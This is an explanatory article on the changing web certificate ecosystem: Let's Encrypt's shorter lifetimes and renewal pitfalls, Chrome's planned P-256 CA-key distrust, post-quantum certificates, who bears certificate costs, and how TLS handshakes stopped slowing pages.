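Many home-made scripts renew certificates at a fixed interval chosen for the old 90-day lifetime. A script that renews every 60 days works well with a 90-day certificate and leaves four days to spare with a 64-day one. With a 45-day certificate, visitors would see a browser warning for 15 days before the script ran. A script with an 80-day interval will fail sooner, when the first 64-day certificates under the new default expire in mid-April 2027. A site using that script will then have no valid certificate for 16 days. Let's Encrypt advises administrators to search their schedules, scripts and written instructions for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83.

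In another common failure, the client renews the certificate but the web server never loads it. A server typically reads its certificate into memory when it starts and keeps using that copy until someone tells it to reload. Visitors can therefore receive the old certificate for weeks after the new one is saved to disk, and a check that looks only at the file won't detect the problem. An unrelated restart might fix it before the old certificate expires, but the window for that shrinks from 30 days with 90-day certificates to 15 days with 45-day certificates. Gran recommends automating the reload and setting up alerts for failed renewals. An alert is more reliable if it comes from a program that connects to the site from outside, as a visitor would.

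The CA can fail too. If Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates for a day, sites with 90-day certificates would be barely affected, because their clients start trying to renew a month before expiry. With six-day certificates renewed on day four, an outage of just over two days would start to take sites offline. Because ACME is a common standard, some clients can switch to a second CA if the first does not respond, but this may not work if the owner has never tested it.

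A CA can also issue faulty certificates. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt was about to switch its default profile to new intermediates, the CA certificates that sign the certificates of individual sites. It then found that related CA certificates lacked a field about their purpose, according to its post *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13, 20th, and 27th*. Let's Encrypt moved its two opt-in profiles back to the old intermediates, issued corrected CA certificates, and completed the switch two weeks late. Switching the opt-in profiles first limited how many sites the mistake could affect, because most sites use the default profile.

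Let's Encrypt's most serious test of revocation came in 2020. Before reusing an earlier authorisation, Let's Encrypt had to recheck the DNS record in which a domain's owner names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. When an order covered several domain names, a bug made the software check one name several times instead of checking each name once. Let's Encrypt could therefore have issued a certificate for a domain whose owner had since forbidden it to do so.

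Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke millions of certificates within five days. It emailed the owners it could reach, and many replaced their certificates in time. But more than a million were still in use at the deadline, and Let's Encrypt decided not to revoke them all on time because visitors to working sites would have seen warnings. It gave priority to revoking the few certificates for sites whose DNS records forbade it to issue them. The others would expire within 90 days.

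This was probably the right decision for visitors, since the bug had put very few of them at risk. Still, a revocation deadline does little good if a CA can't meet it without breaking many sites. Most ACME clients in 2020 looked only at the expiry date, so a person had to step in to replace a certificate early. ARI was made for such cases, but it helps only sites whose clients use it. Cutting authorisation reuse to seven hours will also remove the repeated lookup where the bug occurred.

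### Chrome's deadline for P-256

ECDSA is a signing method based on elliptic curves, and P-256 is a widely used curve with 256-bit keys. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting ECDSA P-256 keys held by certificate authorities (CAs) on 15 March 2027. After that date, visitors to sites that depend on these keys will see a full-page warning.

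The rule covers only the CA's keys. An intermediate certificate signs the hospital's certificate, and a root certificate that comes with the browser signs the intermediate. Chrome will reject the hospital's certificate if the intermediate or the root has a P-256 key, but the hospital's own server may keep one for now. The CA's key matters more because someone who worked it out could impersonate almost any site, not just the hospital's.

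Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256, and two separate pieces of news that week made the background confusing. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) distinguishes between them. The first concerned post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. A group of cryptographers reviewed the attack and concluded that it would take more computation than attacks already known (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*), so it made no practical difference.

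The second came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but it did not name any algorithm. In a joint statement the same day, US agencies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

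The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was "broken", which to cryptographers can simply mean that it is weaker than its design promised. Mozilla has not seen the findings, but it understands that someone has made a substantial advance against at least one widely used system with ordinary computers. It is assuming that well-resourced states could now attack such a system. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, could not confirm that P-256 is broken and offers a more mundane explanation, which is that Google recommends replacement certificates that meet an older NSA standard, and that standard has never allowed P-256. The cryptographer Adam Back also noted that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015.

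An eleven-year-old list doesn't explain why Google acted now, with only about three months' notice. Google also chose a time of year when many companies avoid changing their systems, and its own CA has the most certificates to move. This suggests that Google took the warning seriously, but it is weak evidence about P-256 itself, since nobody has published an attack.

### What automation makes quick

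In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) parsed the CA certificates that Chrome trusts, searched the public logs, and found that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 CA key. Google estimates about 25%. Hurst counted 340 such CA certificates, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's programme. Google Trust Services, a CA that Hurst founded, accounts for 15.2 of the 23 percentage points. Let's Encrypt isn't affected because its elliptic-curve CA keys use P-384, a larger curve.

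Nearly a quarter of the web's certificates have to be replaced in about 100 days. Because certificate lifetimes are short, most sites will change over at an ordinary renewal, without their owners noticing, if the CAs start signing with other keys soon enough. A 90-day certificate issued before 15 December 2026 will expire before Chrome's deadline. One issued as late as 13 January will still come up for renewal in time if the client renews on day 60. Hurst expects nearly all of the affected certificates to expire before the deadline. If they had lasted a year, millions of owners would have needed a special replacement. Owners who installed a certificate by hand should still check every CA key in its chain, as Google advises.

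The CA needs other keys to sign with, which renewal software can't supply. SSL.com is well placed because 48 of its 52 elliptic-curve intermediates already use larger curves, compared with only 30 of 278 at Sectigo and none of the nine at Google Trust Services. Google Trust Services therefore made certificates signed with RSA its default. It aimed to stop issuing from the old chains by about the end of the following week, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). It could move that fast because it already had RSA keys that browsers trusted. A CA without a second set would have to create one and get browser makers to accept it.

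Renewal doesn't necessarily change the site's own key type either. Chrome's rule doesn't currently cover site keys, but Google strongly encourages site owners to move those away from P-256 too. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) recommends that ACME client developers make P-384 the default for elliptic-curve certificates and 3,072 bits the default for RSA.

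A new default in the software may take years to reach every server. Certbot 2.0 made P-256 the default for new certificates but left existing ones unchanged. Certbot's developers also warned that people who had installed it through their operating system would have to wait until the system's own software collection included the new version. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) reports that the EFF is now preparing Certbot for the coming changes on behalf of nearly 50 million domains. Some administrators did not want to wait. *Caddy* (Aragon, 2026) describes how its author changed the settings of a modified Caddy server by hand to get P-384 certificates and stronger encryption.

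### The move to post-quantum certificates

P-384 and RSA are stopgaps, because a large enough quantum computer would break both. The full move to quantum-resistant cryptography has two parts. The more urgent is key exchange, in which the browser and server agree on the secret that encrypts their traffic, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. Key exchange depends on the server's software and settings, so new certificates don't protect it.

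Firefox has supported post-quantum key exchange since October 2024, and 52% of its connections use it. Many servers still don't offer it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that 73% of the browser connections it handles have this protection. But only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, support it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

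The other part is the certificate, because post-quantum signatures are large and a conventional certificate chain contains several. Let's Encrypt plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the CA collects many certificates into a batch and signs the batch once. The browser can obtain the signed batch information separately, so the server only has to send a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* reports that, by Let's Encrypt's calculation, this cuts the data from 7,260 bytes to 736.

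In June 2026, Let's Encrypt planned to launch a test system late that year and a live one in 2027. In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to fund the work through 2027. After the NSA's warning, Let's Encrypt moved its target for the live system to early February 2027, without firmly promising that date. Browsers have to be ready by then. ACME clients need new code to request and handle the new certificates, and clients without it will keep renewing the old kind indefinitely.

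If all these dates hold, post-quantum certificates, the 64-day default and Chrome's ban on P-256 will arrive within about six weeks of one another. Most owners will probably need to do little more than update their software, but administrators with unusual set-ups could have difficulty handling the changes in the spring.

### Operators who cannot automate

Some operators can't easily automate renewal. A firewall or old office equipment may accept a new certificate only through a web page, and in some organisations a manager has to approve every change to a server. Let's Encrypt acknowledges that for many users the hardest part of automation is proving control of the domain. Operators who still renew by hand object that the new limits multiply their work to address a risk they may consider small. They can't buy longer-lived certificates either, because the 47-day maximum will apply to every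 publicly trusted CA.

Let's Encrypt's general answer is that the tools have matured since 2015. The P-256 deadline gives it another argument, that organisations need to be able to replace certificates quickly when a key or signing method turns out to be unsafe, whatever the certificates' intended lifetime. Mozilla recommends ACME to server operators for this reason. For equipment that only staff use, a company can run a private CA, whose certificates Chrome's P-256 rule doesn't cover.

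Private CAs can bring back the problems of manual renewal, though. On 8 July 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates that a machine could use to identify itself to a server, after Google pushed for a rule requiring public CAs to keep these separate from website certificates. Administrators who had used them for internal systems needed a replacement. IT-Administrator's *Step CA als Alternative zu Let's Encrypt* warns that a quickly built private CA often means manual work again, and then very long certificate lifetimes because nobody wants to repeat that work. It recommends private CA software that supports ACME.

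The answer is weakest for a public site whose owner can neither run a client on the server nor let one edit the DNS. The lasting DNS record described earlier would suit them well, but Let's Encrypt has held it back. Unless Let's Encrypt offers it before February 2028, the owner will have to edit the DNS by hand about twelve times a year.

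## Who took over the cost: a nonprofit, hosting companies and content networks

Most owners of small sites no longer pay for certificates, and many have never heard of ACME. But somebody still has to run the CA's servers, guard its signing keys, pay its auditors, and write the software that requests and installs certificates. A nonprofit took on the CA's work, and hosting companies took on much of the rest. They can afford it because each builds one system and uses it for a huge number of sites.

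### The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects, as Aas and colleagues recount. In 2012 Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the EFF led a group designing a protocol to issue and renew certificates automatically. Meanwhile Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led a team at Mozilla that wanted to create a free CA. The two groups heard of each other, joined forces in May 2013, and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) to run the service. They chose a nonprofit because it has no owners to enrich and must be fairly open about its affairs.

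Akamai, Cisco, the EFF and Mozilla promised ISRG its first large sums in late 2014. ISRG hired its first full-time employee in April 2015, eight months before Let's Encrypt opened to the public, and engineers from Mozilla, the EFF and Cisco did much of the early work. In 2018 corporate sponsors supplied 83% of ISRG's funding and individual donors 3%. The mix was broader in the first ten months of 2025, when sponsorships brought in 40%, grants 24% and other contributions 23%, according to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

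Many of the sponsors use the certificates themselves. In September 2026 Let's Encrypt listed Google Chrome, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among its largest funders, with the website builders Squarespace and Wix and the online shop platform Shopify a little further down the list. Alissa Cooper of Cisco wrote in ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* that her company had put Let's Encrypt certificates into several of its products. Sponsorship is a bargain for such companies. Squarespace's software obtained certificates for 5.2 million site names in the winter of 2018–19, which would have cost about $360 million a year at GoDaddy's 2015 price of $69. Squarespace would have negotiated a far lower price, but even at a dollar each the certificates would have cost more than ISRG's budget.

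Sponsors can also leave. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* show that ISRG received $5.2 million and spent $7.8 million in 2023. It ended the year with net assets of $3.4 million, enough for about five months at that rate of spending. Its income recovered to $9.6 million in 2024.

### What one certificate costs

ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two thirds of it on staff. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates since its launch. Dividing all of ISRG's spending up to that point by all of its certificates gives the average cost:

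`$8.7 million / 538 million certificates = 1.6 cents each`

The table shows the same calculation with later figures. It also gives the yearly cost per website, which may be a better measure because one site uses several certificates a year.

| What the figure covers | Spending | Divided by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates issued to January 2019 | $8.7 million (2014–2018) | 538 million | 1.6 cents |
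| Certificates issued in the first ten years | $43.6 million (2014–2024) | 7 billion | 0.6 cents |
| One website for a year, all of ISRG's spending | $7.9 million (2024) | 492 million | 1.6 cents |
| One website for a year, Let's Encrypt programme only | $3.6 million (2024) | 492 million | 0.7 cents |

These are rough figures. The seven billion certificates include some from 2025, while the spending stops at 2024, but adding another year's expenses would only raise the result to about 0.7 cents. ISRG also has other projects now, such as rewriting old internet software in safer programming languages. The last row excludes them by using the programme's expenses from the copy of the 2024 tax return in Civic Intelligence's *Internet Security Research Group*. Adding a proportionate share of ISRG's management and fundraising costs would bring that row's figure to about 0.9 cents.

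ISRG also appears to count every site name as a website, so shop.example.org and mail.example.org would count as two. In January 2019, the 152 million names that Let's Encrypt covered belonged to 46 million registered domains. The cost per registered domain is therefore perhaps three times the cost per name, which is still a few cents a year.

The figures also leave out donated services and labor. Companies gave ISRG services and hosting that would otherwise have been expensive. Volunteers answer questions on its forum, where the average response time in 2019 was 1.8 hours. Richard Körber, a German programmer, wrote an ACME client called acme4j because the official one did not suit him, and published it for anyone to use. In December 2018 and January 2019, acme4j requested 4.6 million certificates, about 8% of the total.

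Growth has cost ISRG very little. Between 2018 and 2024, its spending on Let's Encrypt, including overheads, rose by roughly 40%, while the number of names covered more than tripled. Let's Encrypt added another 270 million names in the next year, bringing the total to 762 million.

Commercial CAs did not cut their prices in response to Let's Encrypt. By mid-2019, none of the five largest paid CAs charged less than in 2015, and GoDaddy's basic certificate had gone up from $69 to $79 and Comodo's from $76 to $92. Their remaining customers perhaps wanted services that Let's Encrypt didn't offer, such as verification of their company's identity or phone support.

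### How a new CA gained trust at once

A cheap certificate is useless if browsers reject it. A new certificate authority can ask browser and operating system makers to include its root certificate, but an approved root reaches a device only when the device gets an update. Aas and colleagues point out that it can take years for a root that Google has accepted to reach most Android phones. If Let's Encrypt had relied only on its own new root in 2015, customers with older phones would have seen a warning when they visited a shop that used it.

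ISRG first tried to buy a root that was already on the lists. Sellers wanted between $1 million and $8 million, depending on how long the root would remain valid and how many devices trusted it. ISRG made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

It then turned to IdenTrust, a CA that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. Under an October 2014 agreement, IdenTrust cross-signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificate, using its own key to vouch for the key that Let's Encrypt signs with. A browser that opens example.com checks that Let's Encrypt signed the site's certificate, that IdenTrust signed Let's Encrypt's, and that IdenTrust is on its list of trusted CAs, so Let's Encrypt doesn't have to be on the list itself. IdenTrust also provided space in data centres that met the industry's audit rules.

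All the major browsers and operating systems had accepted ISRG's own root by August 2018, nearly three years after Let's Encrypt opened. Without IdenTrust's cross-signature, many visitors' devices would have rejected Let's Encrypt's certificates during those years. IdenTrust took a risk by providing it, since browser makers could have held IdenTrust responsible if Let's Encrypt had issued certificates to the wrong people.

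### Why DANE did not spread

DANE, the scheme for publishing a site's key in the DNS, would have removed the need to buy a certificate. It relies on DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to protect DNS records from forgery. DNSSEC had been in place at the top of the DNS since 2010, well before Let's Encrypt existed.

But DANE required browsers and servers to change together, and nobody could arrange that. A site owner who published a DANE record in 2012 still had to buy an ordinary certificate, so the record added work without any benefit. Owners could switch to Let's Encrypt without waiting for anyone else.

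Other schemes failed in the same way, including Sovereign Keys, which Eckersley proposed in 2011. In 2012 he was working on the protocol that became ACME. Aas and colleagues expect plans to record website identities on a blockchain to run into the same trouble. They suggest that a new scheme attach its proofs to ordinary certificates, so that new browsers can check the proofs and old ones can ignore them.

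Aas and colleagues acknowledge that DANE had other weaknesses, so its failure doesn't prove that coordination was the only obstacle. But several quite different designs also failed, which makes coordination the most likely main cause.

### Hosting companies and website builders

Free certificates did not help site owners who could not install them. Many small sites shared a server owned by a hosting company, which controlled the encryption settings. Some companies did not offer HTTPS. Others expected customers to get a certificate elsewhere and upload it, which was a lot to ask of people who had chosen a hosting company to avoid this kind of work.

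A company that runs a site's server can handle the site's certificate itself. If a florist builds a site with Wix and points her own domain name at Wix's servers, Wix's software can obtain, install and renew a certificate for that name without her noticing. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

The saving in labour shows up in Let's Encrypt's records for December 2018 and January 2019. A large hosting company makes its requests from a few internet addresses, while people who run their own servers make theirs from a great many:

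| Software | Site names covered | Addresses making requests | Names per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 5.2 million | Fewer than 50 | More than 100,000 |
| cPanel | 63.8 million | 87,000 | About 730 |
| Certbot | 14.8 million | 1.5 million | About 10 |

cPanel is a control panel, a set of web pages on which a hosting company's customers manage their sites, email and files. Many hosting companies license it rather than write their own. When cPanel added a Let's Encrypt plugin, all of them could offer automatic certificates without writing any ACME code. The plugin alone accounted for about half of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates. cPanel also supplied certificates under its own name, which covered another 45 million site names in early 2019.

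The companies had different reasons to do this:

- **Website builders.** Squarespace and Wix sell to people who want a finished site without technical work, so encryption fits the product. They also write the code behind their customers' pages, and can correct many insecure links in one place. In early 2019, 97% of the encrypted names on Squarespace's network and 85% of those on Wix's had Let's Encrypt certificates.
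- **Blog hosts.** Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, announced encryption for all of its sites in April 2016. It gives many bloggers an address under a domain of its own, such as home.blog, which alone had 1.3 million certified subdomains. Automattic could therefore encrypt those blogs without asking anyone to change anything.
- **Shared hosting companies.** They charge little for each site, so a single long support call about an expired certificate can use up the profit from a customer. Unified Layer, the network behind the brands Bluehost and HostGator, had nearly 34 million names with Let's Encrypt certificates, 27% of all those on live sites.
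- **Makers of home equipment.** AVM gives each of its Fritz!Box routers a name under myfritz.net and has the router obtain a certificate. Owners can then change its settings from outside the home without clicking past a browser warning.

Large organisations with their own servers also saved labour. Before 2019, the Bavarian government's computing centre renewed about 1,500 certificates a year for 2,800 names. Michael Doucha, one of its administrators, told ISRG that the work had been growing but was now negligible.

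A hosting company that sells certificates has the opposite incentive. Aas and colleagues found 1.6 million names on one type of GoDaddy server, and only nine had a Let's Encrypt certificate. The other sites did use HTTPS, probably with GoDaddy's own certificates, which GoDaddy may have included in the price of the website. But GoDaddy earned $79 from a certificate, so it had little reason to tell customers where to get one free.

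About 60% of the domain names that used encryption at Amazon and at the French hosting company OVH had a Let's Encrypt certificate, and many customers there had chosen it themselves. A high share of Let's Encrypt certificates therefore doesn't always mean that the hosting company installed them.

### Cloudflare and other content networks

A content network keeps copies of a website's pages on its own servers around the world so visitors can load them from nearby. Cloudflare, one of the largest, began giving its customers free certificates in 2014, a year before Let's Encrypt opened. Visitors to a customer's site connect to Cloudflare's server first, so Cloudflare can turn on encryption there without changing the owner's server.

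Cloudflare encrypted its customers' sites largely without Let's Encrypt. In January 2019, Aas and colleagues found 13.2 million encrypted names on Cloudflare's servers, of which about 31,000, or 0.2%, had Let's Encrypt certificates. Cloudflare earns money when customers upgrade to its paid services, so free certificates are probably a cheap way to attract customers.

A certificate on Cloudflare's server protects only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. The connection between Cloudflare and the owner's server needs separate encryption. If the owner never sets it up, the visitor's browser shows an HTTPS page that crossed part of the internet as readable text. Cloudflare also has to be able to read the page to copy it. A visitor in a café is safe from the café's router whether or not the owner encrypts the second connection, but has to trust a company they have probably never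 dealt with.

### Servers that turn HTTPS on unasked

People who run their own server have no hosting company to do the work, but the server software can do some of it. Caddy gets certificates by default. The makers of Apache were more cautious and offered a module, mod_md, that gets certificates once the administrator turns it on. Few people were using it by 2019, perhaps partly because many Apache users already had Certbot.

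A new default could have broken some of the many sites already running on Apache. Caddy was new and had no existing sites to break, so its developer could make encryption the default from the start. Its influence was small, though, because few sites used it.

### The objection about concentration

This has left much of the web's security with a few organisations. In early 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of valid certificates and covered 58% of the domain names that used encryption. cPanel covered 21% of those names, Sectigo (formerly Comodo) covered 7%, and no other certificate authority covered more than 4%. In the first quarter of 2026, Let's Encrypt issued 54.4% of all public certificates, according to *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026).

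Counting newly issued certificates overstates Let's Encrypt's position, because sites have to replace its 90-day certificates more often than yearly ones. Let's Encrypt is also much less dominant on busy sites. In September 2019 its certificates secured only 3.7% of new connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because DigiCert and GlobalSign supplied most of the largest sites. That share has probably risen since, but Let's Encrypt's importance still depends heavily on whether one counts sites or visits.

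Early renewal protects most sites from a short outage at Let's Encrypt, but not from a mistake in its checks. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in how it validated domains. The same error at a small CA would have affected far fewer sites. A CA this large is also hard to punish. Browser makers can drop a small CA that breaks the rules, but if they dropped Let's Encrypt, visitors would see warnings at hundreds of millions of site names.

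ISRG is also subject to US law. It can't serve people and organisations on the US Treasury's sanctions list, and sanctions restrict its service to some governments. Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for nearly all of the 792,000 encrypted names under .ir, Iran's national domain. Few other CAs were willing to do so, so the owners of those sites would have had few alternatives if US policy had changed.

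American courts and police can demand information too. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2026) lists 16 criminal subpoenas and two court orders that ISRG complied with in the second half of 2025. It gives the number of national security demands only as a range, from 0 to 249. As of 2019, nobody had forced Let's Encrypt to issue a certificate, for example to help a government intercept a site's traffic. Let's Encrypt never receives a site's private key, so it can't decrypt visitors' traffic.

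Let's Encrypt has reduced the other information it could be made to hand over. At the start of 2025 it was still answering more than four billion queries a day about whether certificates had been revoked. Such queries can show a certificate authority which sites people visit, though Let's Encrypt says it never kept this information. It shut down the query service in August 2025, and it also deleted the millions of email addresses that certificate holders had given it.

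Defenders of the arrangement reply that ACME makes it easy to switch CAs. An owner can enter another CA's address in the client's settings, and the client will register there and order the next certificate. The old certificate works until it expires, so visitors notice nothing. Google Trust Services and ZeroSSL also issue free certificates through ACME, although an owner has to open an account with them first. In 2015, changing CAs meant buying another certificate and installing it by hand.

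This is a good answer for someone who runs one server and has a few weeks' notice, but it is less convincing for an emergency that affects everyone. Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on some days, and the other free CAs might not be able to handle that many at once. Owners whose DNS records allow only Let's Encrypt would also have to change those records.

The florist on Wix can't choose a CA, but Wix can switch all its customers to a new one by changing its own software. Concentration among hosting companies therefore makes changing CAs quicker, as long as the companies have prepared for it. In 2019, half of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates were on just ten networks, and 80% were on a hundred. Most of those sites would have been there anyway, since certificates from other CAs were almost as concentrated. Concentration also creates a dependence on hosting companies that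 ACME can't remove. A hosting company holds its customers' private keys and can read everything their visitors send, and a florist who no longer trusts hers has to move the whole website.

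## How encryption stopped slowing pages down

Encryption can slow a page down in two ways. The browser and server have to do extra calculations, and they have to exchange extra messages before the page can start to load. By 2010, better hardware had made the calculations a small load for most sites. The delay from the messages was harder to reduce because no signal travels faster than light. Over a given distance, the only remedy is to send fewer messages.

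### Processor time

The server's hardest calculation uses its private key, but it happens only once per connection, during the handshake. Encrypting the page afterwards takes little work per byte, but that work adds up for large files.

Gmail turned on HTTPS for all its users in January 2010. *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a talk that the Google engineer Adam Langley wrote up on his blog, ImperialViolet, reports that Gmail needed no additional machines or special hardware to do it. Encryption took less than 1% of processor time, used under 10 kB of memory per connection, and added under 2% to network traffic. One processor core could handle about 1,500 handshakes a second.

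That rate assumed 1,024-bit RSA keys, which certificate authorities were about to phase out. F5, a company that sold encryption hardware, argued that Langley had understated how much computing encryption required. Langley acknowledged in ImperialViolet's *Still not computationally expensive* (2011) that 2,048-bit keys were five times slower. That would mean about 300 handshakes a second on one core, but this was still 26 million a day, far more than most websites need. He also pointed to elliptic-curve keys, which give similar security with much smaller numbers. A P-256 key was about as fast as a 1,024-bit RSA key, and a server could use P-256 with browsers that supported it and RSA with the rest.

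Encrypting the page itself also came to require less computation. Intel's newest chips in 2010 had built-in instructions for AES, a standard encryption method, so they could encrypt data in fewer steps than ordinary software needed.

Google wanted other companies to adopt HTTPS, and a mail service sends much less data than a video service. Mark Watson (2014) of Netflix objected to the cost of HTTPS for content already encrypted on its servers, because Netflix would have had to encrypt enormous quantities of data a second time. For a hobby site or a newspaper, though, Langley's conclusion was almost certainly right.

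The calculations also used little extra energy on phones. Naylor and colleagues attached a power meter to a Samsung phone and loaded a copy of CNN's home page 50 times. HTTPS used about 3% more energy than HTTP over 3G and about 1% more over Wi-Fi, which they did not consider an appreciable increase.

### The handshake, message by message

Extra messages add delay at the start of a connection, just as a sandbox takes time to start before an agent can work in it. Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds (ms) to travel between a visitor's browser and the hospital's server, so a round trip takes 100 ms. With or without encryption, the browser normally first opens a connection with TCP, the protocol that delivers data in the right order and resends anything lost. For an encrypted connection, the TLS handshake comes next. *A TLS full handshake* lists the messages in the older version of TLS, and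 Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out those in the current one.

| Time | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Browser asks to open a TCP connection | The same |
| 50 ms | Server agrees | The same |
| 100 ms | Browser lists the encryption methods it supports (ClientHello) | Browser sends its list and its half of the key exchange (ClientHello) |
| 150 ms | Server chooses a method (ServerHello) and sends its certificate (Certificate) and its half of the key exchange (ServerKeyExchange) | Server chooses a method and sends its half of the key exchange (ServerHello), its certificate (Certificate), a signature (CertificateVerify) and a final check (Finished) |
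| 200 ms | Browser sends its half of the key exchange (ClientKeyExchange) and a final check (Finished) | Browser sends its final check (Finished) and requests the page |
| 250 ms | Server sends its final check (Finished) | Server sends the page |
| 300 ms | Browser requests the page | First byte of the page arrives |
| 350 ms | Server sends the page | |
| 400 ms | First byte of the page arrives | |

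TLS 1.3 saves a round trip by starting the key exchange earlier. In the key exchange, the browser and server agree on a secret even though an eavesdropper can see everything they send. In the classic version, both sides know a public number *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, and the server picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b*. Each side then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number:

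`(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab)`

Both sides now have the same result. The real calculation uses huge numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so a snoop who sees *g^a* and *g^b* can't feasibly work out *a* or *b*. Browsers now mostly use an elliptic-curve version of this method.

The browser and server have to use the same method to agree on a secret key. In TLS 1.2, the browser waits for the server to choose a method before sending its half of the exchange. In TLS 1.3, the browser guesses the method and sends its half at once. The server can then compute the secret as soon as it receives the first message, and include its final check in its first reply. TLS 1.3 also dropped many outdated options, which makes the guess more likely to be right. If the guess is wrong, the browser has to try again with another method, which takes up the round trip it would have saved.

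Some TLS 1.2 connections were already this fast. A technique called False Start lets the browser request the page at 200 ms, without waiting for the server's final check. Langley, Modadugu and Moeller (2016) note in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) False Start* that the technique changes only the timing of messages, so a browser maker can adopt it on its own. Google had been preparing it for Chrome since 2010.

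A browser could also save a round trip through resumption, which means reusing a secret from an earlier connection. But Google found that browsers attempted resumption only half the time, and Naylor and colleagues saw the shortened handshake in just 30% of connections at a European internet provider in 2014.

### Counting to the first byte

The next table shows the time until the first byte of the page reaches the browser, again with a 100 ms round trip. The times exclude the DNS lookup and the server's time to prepare the page.

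| Connection | Open it | Set up encryption | Request and answer | First byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HTTP | 100 ms | None | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| TLS 1.2, new | 100 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms | 400 ms |
| TLS 1.3, new | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms | 300 ms |
| TLS 1.3, resumed with early data | 100 ms | No extra wait | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| QUIC, new | 100 ms for both | Included | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| QUIC, resumed with early data | No wait | No wait | 100 ms | 100 ms |

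Early data is a request that a returning visitor's browser sends with its first TLS message. Without early data, resuming a session in TLS 1.3 lets the server skip sending its certificate but doesn't save a round trip.

QUIC, a newer protocol that replaces TCP, opens the connection and sets up encryption in the same round trip. A new encrypted connection over QUIC is therefore as fast as an unencrypted one over TCP, and twice as fast with early data.

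Distance to the server affects the delay as much as the protocol does. If a content network has a server only a 10 ms round trip away, the first byte arrives in 40 ms over a new TLS 1.2 connection and 20 ms over plain HTTP, a difference few visitors would notice. A company like Cloudflare could therefore remove most of the delay for its customers before TLS 1.3 existed.

### Why early data is risky

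A snoop in the café can't read early data, but can copy it and send it again, which is called a replay. Replays don't work on ordinary requests in TLS 1.3, because their keys depend on a random value that the server picks for each connection. But the browser sends early data before hearing from the server, so a copy looks as genuine as the original. If the request ordered a gift card, the shop might charge the visitor twice.

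A server can keep a record of early data it has accepted and refuse repeats. But large sites have many servers, and keeping their records synchronized is hard. Checking a message's age doesn't solve the problem either. Rescorla suggests allowing about ten seconds for network delays and inaccurate clocks, and an attacker might send billions of replays in that time.

Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau (2018), in *Using Early Data in HTTP*, describe an attack that works even if a server spots the duplicate:

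1. The browser sends an order as early data. The attacker holds up the connection and sends a copy to another of the shop's servers.
2. That server accepts the copy and processes the order.
3. The attacker lets the original connection through. The first server recognises the early data as a duplicate and rejects it, but completes the handshake.
4. The browser sees the rejection and sends the order again as an ordinary request, which the server processes.

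TLS can't prevent this, so the standard lets browsers use early data only for requests that fetch something, never for requests that change something, such as placing an order. A server can also reply "425 Too Early", which makes the browser repeat the request after the handshake.

These rules protect a site only if fetching a page is harmless. Some sites cancel a subscription or delete an item when someone opens a link, and their owners would have to exclude those links from early data. Early data is also easier to decrypt if someone records it and later steals the saved secret. A site that gains little from saving 100 ms can reasonably leave early data off.

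### How HTTPS could be faster than HTTP

With HTTP/1.1, the version in general use until 2015, a connection normally handles one request at a time. Browsers therefore open several connections to fetch a page's images and scripts, and over HTTPS each connection needs a handshake. HTTP/2 carries many requests at once over a single connection.

The HTTP/2 standard also allows unencrypted connections, but the major browsers support HTTP/2 only over TLS, so site owners who wanted its speed had to adopt HTTPS. Chris Palmer (2014) of Google argued that HTTP/2 could not be deployed without encryption, which hides it from equipment along the route that often blocks or damages traffic it doesn't recognise.

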